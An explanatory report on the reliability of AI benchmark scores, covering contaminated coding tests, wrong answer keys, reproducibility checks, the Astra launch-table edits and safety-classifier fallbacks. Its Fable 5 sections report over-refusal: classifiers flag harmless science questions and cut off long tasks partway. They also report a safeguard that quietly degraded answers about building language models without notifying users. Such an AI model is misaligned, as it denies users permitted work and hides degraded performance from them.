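After the first audit, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those with open models. The suspicion was stronger in July because, as Sina noted in its headline, xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI. Sina also repeated internet users' jibe that a sore loser was changing the exam paper. OpenAI was more than 20 points behind Anthropic on Pro as well.

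A change of benchmark had already helped OpenAI once. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because models could copy fixes from the version history. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Claude Code with Fable 5 still came first with 77.

The faults in Pro are real, though OpenAI may well have looked harder for them because it was losing. An outsider described them in February, when OpenAI was still recommending the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis dropped Pro before OpenAI did. The February audit also found contamination in OpenAI's own model. OpenAI could have answered most of the suspicion by publishing its verdict on each task, as it did in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it published its findings on Pro without these verdicts. With them, anyone who had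 the results for each task could have rescored the models on the sound tasks and checked whether Fable 5 still led.

Scale AI doesn't appear to have published a reply to the July audit. SWE-bench's creators don't seem to have directly answered the February audit either, and in June their website still presented Verified as a set for "reliable evaluation" of coding agents.

Other companies kept reporting the scores, with warnings. According to Ganhotra, Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its checks had flagged possible memorisation in part of Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. In April, OpenAI put an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's score on Pro for the same reason. These footnotes are better than no warning, but readers would need a second score that leaves out the suspect tasks to know how much those tasks affect the result.

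The audits have pushed companies towards tests with original tasks. Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which Epoch AI notes limits contamination. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, grades solutions against criteria written by project maintainers and gives zero to any solution that fails an essential criterion. The best model shown, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it also has a stake in the market.

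Companies can prevent leaks more thoroughly by keeping a test private, but then outsiders can't check it for faults. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, and Ganhotra points out that OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it had vetted the tasks. Three developers had approved each task in Verified, a public benchmark, but it still contained faults that took OpenAI's reviewers several rounds to find. An internal test could easily contain similar faults.

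### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A simpler fault in question-and-answer benchmarks is a wrong answer key. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found puzzling questions while testing its agents on Humanity's Last Exam, so it audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of those agents and a group of outside experts. In July 2025, it reported that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points at 95% confidence (quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about half of the answers and that the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

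Humanity's Last Exam included a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong. This rule favours questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 10% of the submitted questions had a wrong official answer, and models could solve 70% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, nearly all of the 100 faulty questions would get through, but only 270 of the 900 sound ones would. Faulty questions would then make up about 27% of the exam. Human review could have caught them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. The same selection effect helps explain why OpenAI found so many faults among the 138 coding tasks that o3 kept failing.

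An update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, put the error rate at 18% in its own check. When experts' objections were counted more strictly, the rate on a health-focused subset was 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

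FutureHouse's 29% is about 93 questions, or 3.7% of the 2,500 in the exam. Its audit doesn't cover mathematics, the largest subject, where a wrong answer may be easier to spot. If 18% to 29% of all the answers were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score 71% to 82%. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, but companies have kept using the full exam. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes the full exam with no note about errors.

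## Can independent evaluators reproduce the published scores?

Independent evaluators can mostly reproduce the published scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight developers' models with results from its own tests and found no significant difference for any of them. Evaluators have had more trouble reproducing scores when a company tested one version of a model and released another, or when a model's safeguards passed some of the questions to a different model.

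### Epoch AI's comparison

For each developer, Epoch used the best-performing model it had tested from releases between 2023 and 2025. It took most of the published scores from papers, release posts and model documentation.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
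| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

Epoch ran a z-test on each pair of scores, dividing the difference by its standard error. The *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction. For GPT-5 it was 0.59, and no *p*-value was near the usual cutoff of 0.05. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare, and it found no sign that companies had raised their scores by majority voting.

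However, the test can only detect large exaggerations. A gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, which means 3.9 points for Grok 4, 6.3 for Opus 4.1 and about 5 for a typical model in the table. A company could have added three points to its score without the test detecting it. Three points can matter a lot in a release table, since all six models in OpenAI's September table are within 3.4 points of one another on this benchmark.

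Combining the models gives a slightly more sensitive test. This excludes Mistral, which never published a GPQA score, so Epoch instead used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the other seven companies reported a higher score than Epoch measured, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. If Epoch's errors are independent, that average has a standard error of about 1.0 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the seven would go the same way one time in eight.

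Epoch's standard errors are also too wide for checking whether its scores match the companies' scores. They include uncertainty from the choice of questions, but Epoch and the companies used the same 198 questions, so their scores can differ only because of run-to-run variation and differences in setup. For Llama 4 Maverick, the simple formula gives a standard error of 3.3 points for a single run, and Epoch reports 2.8. If Epoch averaged 16 runs, as it usually does for GPQA Diamond, the run-to-run part of its standard error would be only about 0.5 points.

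Whether Maverick's 2.8-point gap is statistically significant depends on how many runs Meta averaged. The gap would be about four times its standard error, and almost certainly real, if Meta averaged 16 runs, but only 1.4 times its standard error if Meta used one run, in which case it could plausibly be due to chance. Even a real gap wouldn't prove that Meta exaggerated its score, because a different prompt could also produce one.

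Epoch AI had earlier found a much larger mismatch. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. A ten-point gap would easily have failed the later test. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify them, partly because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and temperature they used. Epoch found no gap this large in the later comparison, which is mild evidence that reporting has become more reliable, although only one of the eight models came from Anthropic.

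An independent score can also be wrong. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and it measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, on this four-choice test, where guessing would get 25%. That score probably understates the model's ability to answer science questions. When an independent score is lower than the company's, the evaluator's answer-matching script is one of the things to check.

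GPQA Diamond is also one of the easiest benchmarks to reproduce, because its questions are public and multiple-choice, and a model needs no tools to answer them. Agreement on an agent benchmark would be more impressive, and there is at least one good example. Anthropic tested a competitor's model, GPT-5.5, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and got 83%. Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, got 81% with the same harness and reasoning effort, a difference of about two tasks.

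Reproducing a score tests whether the company measured it honestly and competently. It can't reveal contamination, because a model that memorised the answers in training will score just as well when an outsider runs the benchmark.

### When the company tested a different version

Epoch's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick matches Meta's within Epoch's margin of error. But the score that got the most attention when Meta released the model in April 2025 belonged to a different version. The 1417 rating Meta advertised put that version second on the leaderboard of LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. LMArena turns users' votes between anonymous answers into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

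Meta did write that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". That version gave longer, chattier answers with many emojis, and developers couldn't download it. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model built to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see the style of the answers, changed its rules, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

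Meta's score was accurate and labelled, but anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a model that voters liked much less. An outside tester could discover this only because Meta had released the weights and LMArena was willing to embarrass a large company that used its site.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large companies could try many versions of a model on LMArena and reveal only the best result. The paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there in the months before the Llama 4 release. It also argued that these companies collected far more data from the site. By its estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

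LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures and called its simulations unrealistic. It said that any developer could submit variants, that it listed only the score of the model a company released, and that it kept collecting new votes after the release.

Both sides have a point, because picking the best of many variants has two effects. The first is that luck inflates the top rating. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest rating among them will be about two standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 8 rating points, that would be 16 points, enough to raise the variant's predicted share of the vote against an equally good rival from 50% to about 52%. Fresh votes gradually remove this error, as LMArena says.

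The second effect is that voters really do prefer some variants, and collecting more votes won't change that. LMArena can reasonably regard this as progress, since the site exists to measure what people prefer. It becomes a problem if the site's voters want different things from a company's customers, or if the company releases a different variant from the one it tested, as Meta did. Outsiders with access to the released model can check whether it differs from the tested variant, but it is much harder to check whether voters and customers want the same things.

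When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of more than 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which no other model had then passed 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10%.

The difference between the two scores is about four times its standard error, too large to be explained by chance. A score of 25% on the 180 problems then in the benchmark has a standard error of 3.2 points, and a score of 10% on the 290 problems Epoch used has a standard error of 1.8 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or an easier set of problems. ARC Prize, which had tested the December model on its own puzzles, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and run with less computing power.

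OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score for o3, close to what Epoch later found, so OpenAI arguably disclosed both numbers. But it put the higher one in the headline, and customers never got the system that produced it.

FrontierMath also had a conflict of interest, because OpenAI had paid for its creation. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and began preparing a set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

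There is decent evidence that Epoch doesn't favour its funder. It published the 10% score for o3, and in June 2026 its own tests put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, the models scored 88% and about 75% on the hardest tier, both in Epoch's standard harness. A separate worry is that a company that has seen the problems can prepare for their style without training on them directly. Epoch's honesty wouldn't prevent that, and only problems the company has never seen can show whether it happened.

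### Claude Fable 5, or Claude Opus 4.8?

Outsiders could be sure which model they were testing with Maverick and o3, but this was difficult with Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for approved partners. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request, and Fable doesn't answer if they detect a topic such as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, so they also flag harmless questions.

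According to Anthropic's system card, what happens next depends on how the person is using the model. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Developers who connect through the programming interface (API) get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on this fallback. Some other Anthropic products always use the fallback and record it as an event in the session. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the coding tool Claude Code recorded this in a separate log entry. An evaluator who read only the answers could mistakenly attribute Opus's answers to Fable.

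Anthropic wrote that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Testers triggered them more often because benchmarks contain far more graduate-level science than ordinary conversations do. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a GPQA Diamond score of 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable scored 55.56% without the fallback, when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, and dropped from second place to 94th.

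The difference of 37.6 points is the share of the test that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable's place, or about 74 of the 198 questions. Fable therefore answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself, and it got at least 89% of those right (55.56 divided by 62.4). Its 94th place reflects how often the classifiers stepped in much more than its knowledge of science.

The higher score is misleading in a less obvious way. Anthropic reported 94.1% on GPQA Diamond for Mythos 5 and gave no score for Fable. Vals AI's 93.18% differs from that figure by less than its margin of error, so a check like Epoch's would have found no significant difference. But the scores agree because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at these questions, not because Vals AI repeated the test on the same model. On a benchmark this close to saturation, replacing one strong model with another can leave the score almost unchanged.

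The effects of the safeguards can be hard to separate from ordinary differences in setup, as on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic's card gives Mythos 5 a score of 59.0% without tools. Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 taking over on 9% of the questions. Around four of the six missing points probably come from the way Artificial Analysis runs the exam rather than from this fallback. Its score for Opus 4.8 was also lower than Anthropic's, at less than 46% compared with 49.8%.

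Long tasks created another complication because the safeguards could trigger partway through. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on several of its benchmarks, most refusals by the next version, Fable 5.1, came after the model had begun its analysis. Fable had typically run four commands before it was blocked. If another model finishes the task, the result doesn't measure the performance of either model alone.

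To avoid this problem, Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, separates the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself from those on which Opus took over. On the tasks it completed by itself, Fable passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. When the tasks on which Opus took over are included, Fable passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The method is sensible because it compares all three models on the same tasks, but the classifiers determine which tasks remain, and those tasks contain less biology and security than the full test.

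Anthropic could also change the safeguards at any time. In the first version, one safeguard reduced Fable's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models without notifying users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's estimate that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An evaluator who tested Fable on AI research couldn't have known whether a poor result came from the model or the safeguard. Within days, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus. Later, Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both models, and outsiders couldn't repeat any tests during the suspension.

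Evaluators have since started to account for these fallbacks. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, which Epoch also uses, now counts them for each task. For Fable 5.1, Vals AI published several scores both with and without credit for tasks on which an Opus model helped. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the model's overall index only slightly, from 67.87% to 66.85%. On SRE Bench, where an Opus model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69%, because 32 of the 60 tasks originally counted as successes had involved that help.

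### What each kind of score tells a user

Anthropic's card includes enough Terminal-Bench 2.1 results to compare three ways of scoring the same underlying model. Anthropic published the first two scores in the table below. The range in the third row follows from its statement that 20.9% of Fable's trials fell back to Opus 4.8. Counting those trials as failures gives a score between 63.4% and 79.1%. The score can't be higher than 79.1% because Fable completed only that share of the trials by itself. It would be 63.4% if every fallback trial had succeeded, since all 20.9 points would then be subtracted from the 84.3% score that includes them.

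| What the score measures | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Whose experience it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | Approved partners |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback | 84.3% | App users, and developers who switch on the fallback |
| Fable 5, with refusals counted as failures | 63.4% to 79.1% | Developers who use the API's default settings |

The Mythos score is the best of the three for judging how far AI has advanced, or how dangerous the model would be if someone got around its safeguards, but it is a poor guide for a buyer. Opus 4.8, which costs half as much per token, scored 82.7% on the same test. A customer who uses Fable with the fallback gains 1.6 points over Opus, but would expect more than five based on the Mythos score.

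The most relevant score also depends on the buyer's work. A company that builds shopping websites will rarely trigger the safeguards, and Fable and Mythos are practically the same model for its purposes. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic measured 95% for Fable and 95.5% for Mythos. A genetics laboratory should look at scores with the fallback and ask separately how often the fallback occurs. If the laboratory's software can't handle a refusal, only the lowest score applies.

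Anthropic's summary table has separate columns for Mythos and Fable, which is good practice, but only 4 of its 26 rows have scores for both. The biology, health and general science rows have scores only for Mythos, although these are the areas where Fable's users are most likely to get responses that differ from Mythos's. The distinction also tends to be lost when others report the scores. The Decoder, for example, reported 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro for Fable 5, but the system card gives that score for Mythos and 80% for Fable. The 0.3-point difference is minor, but a reader of the article would have no reason to expect larger differences on other benchmarks.

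OpenAI treated Fable differently across benchmarks in its comparison table for GPT-6 Astra. It used a fallback on one medical test, left some biology and chemistry scores blank, and put Mythos scores in the Fable columns for the hacking benchmark ExploitGym and for ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a screen.

OpenAI didn't say why it used Mythos, but there is an obvious reason for ExploitGym. According to Anthropic, Fable's classifiers prevent it from making any progress on such tasks, so testing Fable would have produced a score close to zero or measured Opus instead. OpenAI had also run Astra without its production safeguards, so comparing it with Mythos was fairer to Anthropic and more informative about the models than comparing it with Fable. Safeguards should hardly matter on ScreenSpot-Pro, where OpenAI most likely used a Mythos score because it was the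 one available.

The label is still misleading, because a security professional who read only the table would conclude that Fable 5.1 can turn about 30% of known flaws into working attacks, when it will refuse to try. The version of Astra that OpenAI launched also refuses to write such attacks, so the row compares two abilities that almost no customer could buy. A column headed "Mythos 5.1" would have made that clear for at least one of the two.

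### What independent evaluators can't do

Outside testers depend on the companies for access. Artificial Analysis supported Anthropic by testing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 before their release, so it could publish its scores at launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) disclosed that it tested Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback and that an Opus model produced about 4% of the output. Other testers get less time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time for only one level of reasoning effort on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI later printed the resulting score, 30.2%, beside Astra's best result from several levels.

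Early access also gives a company some power over its testers, since it can invite someone else next time. ARC Prize's policy is to publish results within 30 days of a model's release and to refuse any longer embargo from a sponsor. Such a rule protects the results of tests that take place, but it can't make a company allow testing, which is one argument for making outside testing mandatory.

The terms of access can prevent a test. Anthropic keeps all requests to Fable and Mythos for 30 days to help detect misuse, and says it won't train models on them. ARC Prize requires companies to retain none of its data, because its semi-private puzzles would be worthless if a developer could study them. ARC Prize therefore declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, but offered to publish results if it could test without handing over the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Some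 other evaluators held back their private questions for the same reason.

Both positions had reasonable grounds. An attack spread over many requests is hard to detect without records, and an outsider can't easily verify a promise not to train on test questions. But the disagreement left the strongest public model of the time without a score on one of the best-known independent benchmarks. In September, OpenAI's table still had dashes for Fable 5 and 5.1 on ARC-AGI-3. By November, ARC Prize was listing a score for Fable 5.2, so the two organisations had presumably reached an agreement.

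Private questions also make it harder to check the evaluator. Anyone can read the full record of Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond runs, including each answer and how the scoring script marked it. For FrontierMath, Epoch shows only the model's work on ten public problems.

Cost also limits what independent evaluators can reproduce. Running Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5 cost Artificial Analysis about $2,200, more than for any model it had tested before. Running GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort later cost $6.24 and took 19 minutes for each task in Artificial Analysis's index. These sums are small for a company like OpenAI, but evaluators test dozens of models, and running several trials of each would multiply the cost.

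Tight budgets can affect the quality of the results. In posts collected in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had exceeded the $10,000 limit for a run. ARC Prize had also rewritten the standard prompt to encourage models to carry notes forward, but didn't retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. For a while, its leaderboard therefore contained scores from two different prompts, even though a single organisation ran it.

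Evaluators also revise their tests, so an independent score can go out of date as quickly as a company's. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index in June and 62 in September. Astra had 61.2 in OpenAI's launch table and now has 57. The scores probably changed because Artificial Analysis replaced some of the benchmarks in the index, as it has to when models saturate them. Comparing Astra's current score with Fable's from June gives a gap of 7.9 points, but the gap was 0.9 in OpenAI's table, which used one version of the index. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks that people underestimate the difficulty of independent evaluation, and that creating a meaningful benchmark at the frontier is harder than raising a score on an existing one.

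Many evaluators take money or free computing from the industry they test. ARC Prize accepts donations and API credits from AI companies. It names its donors and bars staff from decisions about testing companies in which they have a personal interest. A panel of three academics reviews its methods, though not its individual results. Epoch AI funds its benchmarking mainly through philanthropic grants but has also taken commissions, the most controversial of which was FrontierMath.

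Disclosure lets readers discount a result, but they will rarely know by how much. An evaluator's track record is a better guide to how much to trust its results. Both Epoch and ARC Prize have published scores well below the ones OpenAI advertised.

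## When do the numbers come out, and what do readers make of them?

Most of a model's scores come out on one day, and many people read about them before outsiders have checked more than a few. Scores can also change after publication. OpenAI altered several in its GPT-6 Astra post within hours of releasing the model on September 3, 2026. Within two days, it had reversed the changes that drew the most criticism.

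### From the last test run to the first outside result

A company may still be testing its model while it prepares the announcement. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, says scores routinely shift in the final hours before a launch. According to TNW, he says this is because the model's version and settings, the harness and the grading may all still be changing.

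Some reporters see the numbers at this stage. Under an embargo, a company sends them a draft on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. This gives them time to read a long document and call experts, but the draft may not match the final post. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an article for Fortune, reported that OpenAI's embargoed draft gave Astra 98.6% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, while the published post gave 99.9%.

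Reporters may also hear the company's interpretation before the public sees the table. The day before the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence, according to TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied one of the launch's most striking scores, called Astra meaningful progress but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

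For part of the afternoon when OpenAI released Astra, people could read an outside evaluator's results more easily than the company's own. OpenAI put its post online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, then withdrew it. At 3:32 p.m. the company announced Astra on X with a link that led to an error message. ARC Prize published its own scores on X seven minutes later. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces that post with the time shown as 7:39 p.m., four hours ahead of Eastern time. Fortune could load OpenAI's post properly by about 5 p.m.

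Outside results came this quickly only because OpenAI had given some evaluators access before the release. Artificial Analysis also had scores on the first day, and Willison quoted them that evening. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, says paying customers were frustrated that many influencers had early access and they didn't. Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, complains that enthusiasts got early access while sceptics did not. If Marcus is right, the first personal impressions of a model will tend to be too favorable, though neither he nor Latent Space measures by how much.

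### Late system cards

A model card can come out weeks after the benchmark scores. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and its model card is dated August 20, six weeks later. In the meantime, people could use both models and read about their benchmark scores, but neither model had a card describing the company's safety tests.

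Both companies now publish model cards, including those for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. This is better than publishing none, but the cards may not have been available on the first day. A card's timing should be measured from when the public could first use the model, even if the company called that version a preview or an experiment. Otherwise a company could delay its card for as long as it kept the label.

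OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of the release and has since changed it several times. On September 22, 19 days after the release, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on the medical test HealthBench because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anyone who read the card in launch week saw the wrong scores and would have had to check it again to learn of the correction.

### How the numbers in the Astra post changed

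Forlini compared copies of OpenAI's release post that an internet archive had saved during the afternoon. The first five copies, from 2:23 p.m. to 3:11 p.m., listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and the sixth, from 5:20 p.m., listed it as 2%. The table below combines Forlini's findings with the post as it stood on September 5.

| Score | Sept 3, 2:23 p.m. | Sept 3, about 5:20 p.m. | Sept 4 | Sept 5 |
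|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Recent software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% throughout, so the edits doubled its lead over Fable 5.1, from 9.8 to 19.6 points, just as most people could open the post for the first time. The order of the models was the same in every version.

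The other edits didn't all favor Astra. On the test of recent software flaws, an edit raised Sol's score and roughly halved Astra's relative advantage. On hallucinations, Astra's lead shrank from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points, but the ratio between the two models' scores grew from about three to nearly five.

OpenAI also made some less noticed changes. On the day of the release, Zeeb (2026) copied many of the scores into *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, and several differ from those in the September 5 post. Fable 5's score on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 42.0% in Zeeb's copy and 44.5% in the later post. On the biology test GeneBench Pro, Astra's lead over Sol is 9.1 points in Zeeb's copy (37.8% against 28.7%) and 4.8 points in the later post (37.1% against 32.3%).

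Zeeb's article contains copying errors, but its Terminal-Bench scores for Fable 5 and Opus 5 match the ones Anthropic had published, which suggests that OpenAI first used Anthropic's numbers and later replaced them. TNW also notes that two Claude scores on HealthBench Professional went up, but concludes that the pattern of edits "runs mostly one way". The pattern looks mixed when the changes to Terminal-Bench and GeneBench Pro are included.

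OpenAI may have kept editing the post after September 5. A Japanese edition saved on September 10 gives Fable 5 a score of 90.2% on FrontierMath, where the English version had given 87.8%. The two editions may instead have come from different drafts.

OpenAI raised its reported ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% to 99.9% by replacing the result at maximum reasoning effort with the one at "high". ARC Prize measured both in the same harness, and the change fits OpenAI's stated policy of reporting the highest score at any effort level. However, the same post quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. That figure describes the maximum-effort run, so it and the 99.9% score come from different runs.

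### Was it noise, a mistake or spin?

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so the numbers would represent its best estimate of how the available models perform. It first told Fortune that it had withdrawn the post because of a bug in its publishing system, then blamed an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it had nothing to do with the scores.

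Noise could explain the FrontierMath changes. The scores in that row are consistent with a 41-problem test, on which 40 correct answers make 97.6% and 36 make 87.8%. If so, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32, then 34, then back to 36. If a model had an 85% chance of solving each problem, two independent runs would differ by at least four problems a little over a quarter of the time. Differences that large would be less common if the model always solved some problems and always failed others, as models tend to do. But even if the scores came from different runs, chance doesn't explain why OpenAI switched from one run to another and back.

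Whether chance could explain the difference in hallucination rates depends on the size of the test. If OpenAI had run Astra on two independent sets of 100 questions, a difference as large as the one between 4.2% and 2.0% would arise by chance about 37% of the time. With 1,000 questions in each set, that would fall to about 0.5%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford University, found that the system card "doesn't even include the number of test items", according to TNW. Without that number, readers can't check OpenAI's claim that the variation was ordinary noise.

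Reuel and Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Their criticism fits OpenAI's use of the best score at any effort level, but it fits the edits less well. OpenAI lowered Sol's hallucination rate along with Astra's, as would happen if it had changed the grader or the questions, and it restored the less flattering numbers within about a day. If the company had only wanted the best score, it would probably have kept the 2.0%.

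OpenAI may have mixed up two versions of the table, or it may have tried to make Astra look better and stopped when people noticed. Either would explain most of the pattern, including the reversals. 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026) favors the second explanation and says that OpenAI restored the original hallucination rates after people confronted it with screenshots. The timing fits both explanations, but a mix-up is somewhat more likely because OpenAI had little to gain from changing many of the scores it edited.

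Earlier cases such as Meta's Llama 4 also made readers quicker to be suspicious. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged that model's results.

Chen considers late changes normal but proposes that a company revising a published score should say what changed. A note such as "We replaced Fable 5.1's score because the first run used the wrong settings" would have settled most of this dispute. The rule would take companies very little effort to follow, and it wouldn't discourage them from correcting real mistakes.

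OpenAI already does something close to this in the system card's change log. The release post, which far more people read, had no correction note on September 5. The log's entry about HealthBench gives the reason for the correction but not the old and new scores, so a reader needs a saved copy of the earlier card to know how big the mistake was.

### What happened to the numbers in the press

TNW's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with "just 7.8%" for its predecessor. The two scores came from different harnesses, and TNW later acknowledged that it had left this out. Its follow-up story about AGI described Astra as reaching human parity on the same basis.

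ARC Prize had released both of Astra's scores the day before TNW published its launch story on September 4. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, had put the lower score first in the headline on launch day. ARC Prize's post on X also gave both scores and had about 293,000 views when Marcus copied it. OpenAI's table mentioned the two settings only in a vague footnote, but a reporter who checked ARC Prize's own page would have found the problem.

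TNW's launch story was also too sceptical in places. ARC Prize had run its own tests of Astra, but TNW wrote that nobody had independently reproduced any of the scores. TNW also wrote that OpenAI had compared Astra only with its own previous model, when OpenAI's table has four columns for rival models. Someone who read only this article would have put too much trust in the ARC-AGI-3 comparison and doubted the rest of the table more than they should have.

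The Decoder misreported a result from OpenAI's February audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It wrote that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed, but that figure applied only to the 138 tasks OpenAI had audited. The Decoder's version implies about 297 flawed tasks instead of 82.

OpenAI had said that it audited only a subset, so the error probably came from shortening the sentence. A quick calculation would have exposed it. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If they made up 59.4% of the whole benchmark, the best models should have scored little more than 40%, but they were scoring about 80%.

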